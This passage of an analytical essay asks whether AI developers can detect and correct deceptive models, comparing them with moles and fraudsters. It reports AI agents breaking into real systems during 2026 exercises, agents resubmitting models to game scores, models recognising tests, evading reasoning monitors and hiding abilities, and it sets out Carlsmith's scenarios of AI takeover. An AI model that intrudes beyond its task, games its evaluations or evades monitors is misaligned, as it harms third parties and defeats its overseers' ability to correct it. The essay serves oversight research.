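Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers in a model with one billion parameters to 14 per cent in one with 405 billion. This is encouraging because developers most need the method for their largest models. But undetected lies could have made up at most 1 per cent of answers if the detector had still caught 99 per cent of lies after training. Some of the 14 per cent may be honest answers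 that the AI judge mistook for lies, since its verdicts matched people's 91 per cent of the time in the earlier study. Training had probably also made the remaining lies harder to detect, and retraining the detector on the finished models did not noticeably change the results.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a detector trained on one kind of conversation and used on another could flag too many honest answers to be practical. Developers therefore need known lies of roughly the kind they are looking for.

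In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly. The models acted covertly less often afterwards, but also became more likely to notice that they were being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none that it does. If training raises the share it recognises from 20 to 80 per cent, its measured misbehaviour falls from 8 to 2 per cent, although it behaves as before whenever it thinks the situation is real. Redwood Research warns that training on staged temptations, or on cases that resemble them, could have this effect.

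### Ten failures that were already visible

The most hopeful result so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores on three to five tests.

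The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap between the original and a perfect score for flattery, 82 per cent for deception and 96 per cent for cheating. All ten faults also shrank on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues kept the unseen test out of the agents' search, but they used it to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fair measure of the winners. They therefore relied on a further audit, in which another AI invented new situations, and nearly all the faults had shrunk there too. When agents worked to improve their score on a single test, the gains didn't carry over to others. An agent's best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, some of them lucky. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model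 in the hope of a better score.

Chen and colleagues paired a fault with a model only if the model scored below 0.9 out of 1 on every test for that fault, which left room for improvement. All ten faults were therefore visible from the start. They would have left out a model that hid a fault perfectly, because it would have scored close to 1. The study is good evidence that trial and error can reduce faults that tests reveal, including lying, but it doesn't show whether this works for faults the tests miss. They acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve when nobody has a test for a fault. They also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

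In 2026, Anthropic found a fault of the other kind. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in hacking exercises broke into real outside systems, because the exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness before, but its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The models did not try to hide what they had done. Nobody had thought to test them on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could be solved only by going outside it.

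Anthropic then recreated the most worrying case as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. On a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, more alignment training also reduced the underlying fault, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. This is some evidence that correction addressed a cause of the harmful behaviour. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave in a real one. One of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

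### What would show that correction reaches the cause

Developers could train against one detector and judge the result with another that works differently. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and that each detector flags 16 of them and no honest models, with independent errors. The developers train the models flagged by the first detector until it flags none. If training made them all honest, only the 4 models that the first detector missed are still deceptive, and the second should flag about 3. If training only hid the deception from the first detector, the second should still flag 16. If it flagged 8, that would suggest that about 10 models were still deceptive and that training had reformed about 10 of the 16.

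This works only if training against the first detector doesn't also make the second less effective. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests a test of this kind, but a commenter on it doubts that researchers can yet find enough detectors that fail independently. Researchers could measure the problem on models with planted secrets, such as the 56 in *AuditBench*. They would train against one detection method, then measure how often the planted behaviour still occurred and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting it.

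Correcting the cause of a fault should also reduce other faults with the same cause. Suppose a model lies to customers and cheats on programming tests because it cares only about its score. Training it to value honesty might reduce both faults, whereas training it to avoid particular lies should leave the cheating unchanged. Researchers could correct the lying, measure the cheating, and measure both again after months of training on other work. They would need test situations that the model can't distinguish from real ones, or they would need to compare its behaviour when it says it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

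Developers would need many such trials before choosing correction over discarding. In the opening example, correction has to work about 95 per cent of the time to be as good as discarding. If it worked exactly that often, it would still succeed on 20 planted models in a row more than a third of the time. Researchers would need 59 successes in a row before the chance of such a run at that rate fell below 5 per cent.

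## How a deceptive AI differs from a spy, a hacker or a fraudster

AI developers can experiment on their opponent more freely than any mole hunter or bank can. A developer who needs 59 trials of a correction method can train 59 models with planted secrets. The FBI could not rerun the case of its mole Robert Hanssen, so it could only guess what he would have done if somebody had checked his bank account. But developers do much worse on some of the other conditions for learning by trial and error.

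| Condition | Moles | Intruders | Fraudsters | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives | Sometimes, but it usually takes a defector or an archive. | Often, because ransom crews announce themselves and old backups expose some spies. | Usually for stolen cards, because cardholders complain, but seldom for exaggerated claims. | Nobody knows, because records show what a model did but not what it was aiming at. |
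| It arrives soon enough | Rarely, since Ames lasted nine years and Rocha 49. | Within weeks for most criminals, but sometimes after more than a year for spies. | Within weeks for most card fraud. | Within weeks or months for the break-ins of 2026, none of which the models tried hard to hide. |
| It comes from many cases | No, since Herbig's study covers 209 people in nearly 70 years. | Yes, because many crews reuse the same tools. | Yes, since one study of card payments alone included about 150,000 frauds. | Yes for open misconduct, but there is no known case of a model that hid its aims throughout training. |
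| The defender can provoke it | Only partly, because loyal staff can imitate a thief but may not think like one. | Yes, because firms can hire testers to break in. | Partly, because a bank can check payments at random but will find few frauds. | Yes, because developers can plant secrets and rerun models, unless the model recognises the test. |
| The defender survives his errors | Yes, although some of the agents he was running did not. | Usually, although a bad breach can ruin a single firm. | Yes, because each loss is small. | Yes so far, but perhaps not once a system can overpower its makers. |

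### What developers can do that the FBI could not

Graves argues that an employer can watch a human officer, question him and check his finances but cannot inspect his thoughts. An AI model is partly open to inspection, because its developers can study its training data, probe its parameters, pause it, copy it and test it at scale. She concludes only that an agency that could have inspected a model and chose not to will find that choice hard to defend later, not that AI is safer than people.

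Developers can investigate why a model did something by rerunning the task under different conditions. Investigators couldn't do this with the spy Aldrich Ames, since they had no way to return him to 1985 with more money and see whether he would still have approached the KGB. Suppose a model deletes a log file during a task that included a note saying somebody would review the log. The developers can restore the model and its files to the moment before the deletion, then run the task 500 times with the note and 500 times without it. If the model deletes the file in 200 of the runs with the note and 10 of the runs without it, they have good evidence that the note prompted the deletion.

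Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to read some of a model's internal activity. A model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores. The researchers can therefore score a description without already knowing what the activation represents.

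Anthropic used the method to look for cases where its Claude models suspected a test but did not mention it. One test checked whether a model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files. The model never said that it suspected a test, but the descriptions showed signs that it did 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

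A developer could use these descriptions to discard tests in which the model suspected it was being tested. If a model passes 1,000 tests and the descriptions show suspicion in 160, the other 840 passes are better evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. But if the descriptions reveal only half of the suspicions, another 160 of those 840 passes should be discarded too, and the developer can't tell which.

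At these rates, a deceptive model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would often get caught, since it would mistake about three-quarters of the programming problems for real work. A more cautious model would behave well unless it was sure nobody was testing it. Anthropic's figures don't show how often a model is sure of that.

The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was given. Researchers can easily catch such errors, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes too much computation to use on every word of a long record or to monitor a model throughout its training. In an auditing game, investigators using it found a model's hidden motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, up from less than 3 per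 cent without it.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Reading what a model writes as it works through a problem takes much less effort than interpreting its activations. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, which quotes the document that accompanied the model.

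OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to try. It saw no sign that they hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety rules.

A model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time, which makes the improvement harder to measure. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor caught 9, while the new one misbehaves in 8 and the monitor catches 4. The developer sees misconduct fall by more than half, when it has fallen by a fifth. OpenAI could avoid this error by checking what the model did rather than what it wrote, as long as the harm shows in its actions.

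Some of the change may come from how companies choose to build their models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. AI companies partly control how readable their models' reasoning is, as the FBI could not with Hanssen's, but a more efficient design may tempt them to accept less readable reasoning.

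### An opponent that outgrows its examiners

The people hunting Ames were about as clever as he was. Some fraudsters are slightly cleverer than the bank's investigators, but they don't become much more capable between one audit and the next. An AI developer may face a much more capable opponent every few months, and most of what the developer knows about it comes from testing earlier models.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed a goal that outlasted a single task, an understanding that people would stop them if they noticed, and greater abilities to become like the slaves in Scott Alexander's parable. The agents never discussed copying themselves to unmonitored computers, and Alexander thinks they probably couldn't have done it. Developers are working to give their agents longer tasks and greater abilities because customers want both.

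A defender can use simple safeguards against a cleverer opponent. A bank clerk doesn't need to outwit a fraudster if two people have to sign every large transfer, but he does need to know which transfers are dangerous. A developer who can't follow a model's work may need another AI to judge whether it is dangerous, and then has to trust that AI too.

### Who would play the defector?

A Russian source exposed Hanssen, and a Cuban officer told the CIA that its spies in Cuba were secretly working for Cuba. Both informants had worked for the service that ran the deception. A model whose hidden goal came from training has no such service. Nobody gave it orders or kept a file on it, so no officer can defect with evidence against it.

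Another copy of a deceptive model might inform on it, but the copy would probably have the same goal. Developers can also train models to report what they learned in earlier training. This works best if a model's tendency to confess is stronger than its tendency to hide, and developers don't know whether it is. The model's activations more closely resemble a foreign intelligence service's archive, since whatever the model is concealing must be represented somewhere inside it, but researchers have only begun to learn how to interpret them.

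Developers often keep records of every command an agent ran, and they can read them whenever they want. Counterintelligence services have sometimes had to wait for a foreign government to fall before they could read its files. In 2026 developers' records exposed several break-ins that both the developers and most of the victims had missed.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was practising research on public information. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model tried to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it found a way to run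 commands on the server without a password, and it read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

Nobody in Australia noticed when an OpenAI agent hacked a government health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

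In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, in the version that IT-Online reproduces. OpenAI had its own records of the run and had known about the breach for four weeks when it sent the email, yet it misjudged the damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

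Anthropic found break-ins by its own models in a similar way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers the first three of the four that Anthropic has disclosed. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It identified all three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

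Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them, so Anthropic needed to know what to search for. One of the models published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the registry's defences removed it after about an hour. But nobody connected the package with Anthropic until the company read its own records.

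The models in these cases weren't trying to hide from the people who ran them. Anthropic's models believed for most of their runs that they were attacking a simulation, and they wrote out their reasoning. The discoveries came late because nobody was looking, just as nobody at the FBI was reading the record of Hanssen's computer searches. A model trying to conceal a break-in could be harder to catch if it left its reasons out of what it wrote or spread the work over many runs that looked harmless.

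Damage can help to expose hidden opponents, as defectors do. The discovery of the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to the Australian breach and Anthropic to its three incidents, all of which had gone unnoticed. The arrests of the CIA's sources in 1985 started mole hunts in much the same way.

Some harms from a deceptive AI would have no victim to report them. Graves worries about AI that helps intelligence analysts decide which reports matter. If it slanted its summaries, they would still look tidy and plausible, and the analysts would not see the reports it left out. If the agency found out six months later, it would have to work out which of its judgements to reopen. The company that made the model could correct it, but could not withdraw intelligence estimates the agency had already issued.

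### When a mistake leaves no second try

Individual defenders don't always survive. According to Cyprus Mail, a data breach in 2024 pushed MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, into administration, but other firms could still learn from the breach. Card issuers and intelligence services have survived many errors, and when some failed, others carried on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" is about errors that would leave nobody to try again. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that, in one sense, a person's first sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because poisoned water could kill him. Nobody worries about it, because poison is so unlikely. A failure that would be final isn't necessarily likely. People also sometimes succeed the first time at something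 very difficult, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

Carlsmith thinks the phrase is most useful for the first moment when AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then, people are safe because AI can't do this, and afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. He distinguishes four ways this moment could come.

1. One AI could take over without help from any other. He counts copies of a model that work towards the same goal as one AI. People might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI.
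2. Several AIs could take over by working together, if they were able to coordinate. This is harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AIs to hold other powerful AIs in check, and those AIs might all join the same plot. People could try to deny them any unmonitored way to communicate.
3. Several AIs could seize power at about the same time without coordinating. A war might give them all the same opportunity, or one AI's rebellion might encourage the rest. Cutting off their communications would not be enough to prevent this.
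4. Several AIs could seize power separately over a long period. People would have more time to notice each attempt and undo it.

As Carlsmith points out, no human being could take over today's world without other people's help, so no spy or fraudster has posed that threat to their opponents.

The fourth case depends heavily on feedback delay. Suppose one AI a month escapes its developer's control and starts collecting money and computers. If people find and stop each one after two months, about 2 are loose at any time, but if it takes them two years, about 24 are loose, and people may no longer be able to stop them all. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, even though the model wasn't hiding.

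Carlsmith adds that an AI's chance of success is a matter of degree, so there may be no single critical moment. Suppose five successive systems would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of taking over if they tried. If the first one tries, people will almost certainly survive and learn that their methods don't work. If every system waits until its chance is better than even, the first attempt anyone sees will have a 90 per cent chance of success. People could therefore learn more from impatient AIs than from patient ones.

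Some optimists reply that AI systems have been improving in steps, so developers will make many attempts at alignment before any system can overpower humanity. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that the case for putting its probability above 98 per cent fails. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that reasoning about future AI was hopeless. He wrote that somebody told 50 years ago that everyone would carry an AI in their pocket and rely on it for directions might have feared that it could take over the world, yet nobody worries about Apple's Siri.

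Siri is reassuring because it plainly can't do much harm, so it tells us little about a system that could. The point about gradual improvement is stronger, because developers have already had dozens of survivable failures to study, and after the break-ins of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to monitor their models more closely. But practice with careless systems prepares people for a patient one only if it makes some of the same mistakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, says that most current models seem pretty well aligned but still calls the problem unsolved.

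Carlsmith says that much depends on whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives while the stakes are low. He leaves open whether they can do so if the AI is working to prevent it. Another reader worried that people could lose control even if no AI were able to seize it, because they might start something that goes badly and be unable or unwilling to stop it. The CIA could dismiss Ames as soon as it was sure he was a spy, but a company may hesitate to withdraw a model on evidence as weak as the evidence against most moles, especially if its customers depend on the model and its rivals are about to release a better one.

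For now, developers can often argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Carlsmith notes that relying on this argument is itself a critical try, since a mistake about what the model can do would put people in danger. The argument's advantage is that abilities are easier to test than motives. But a model can hide its abilities too, and in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, the auditors who looked for models doing this did worse than chance.
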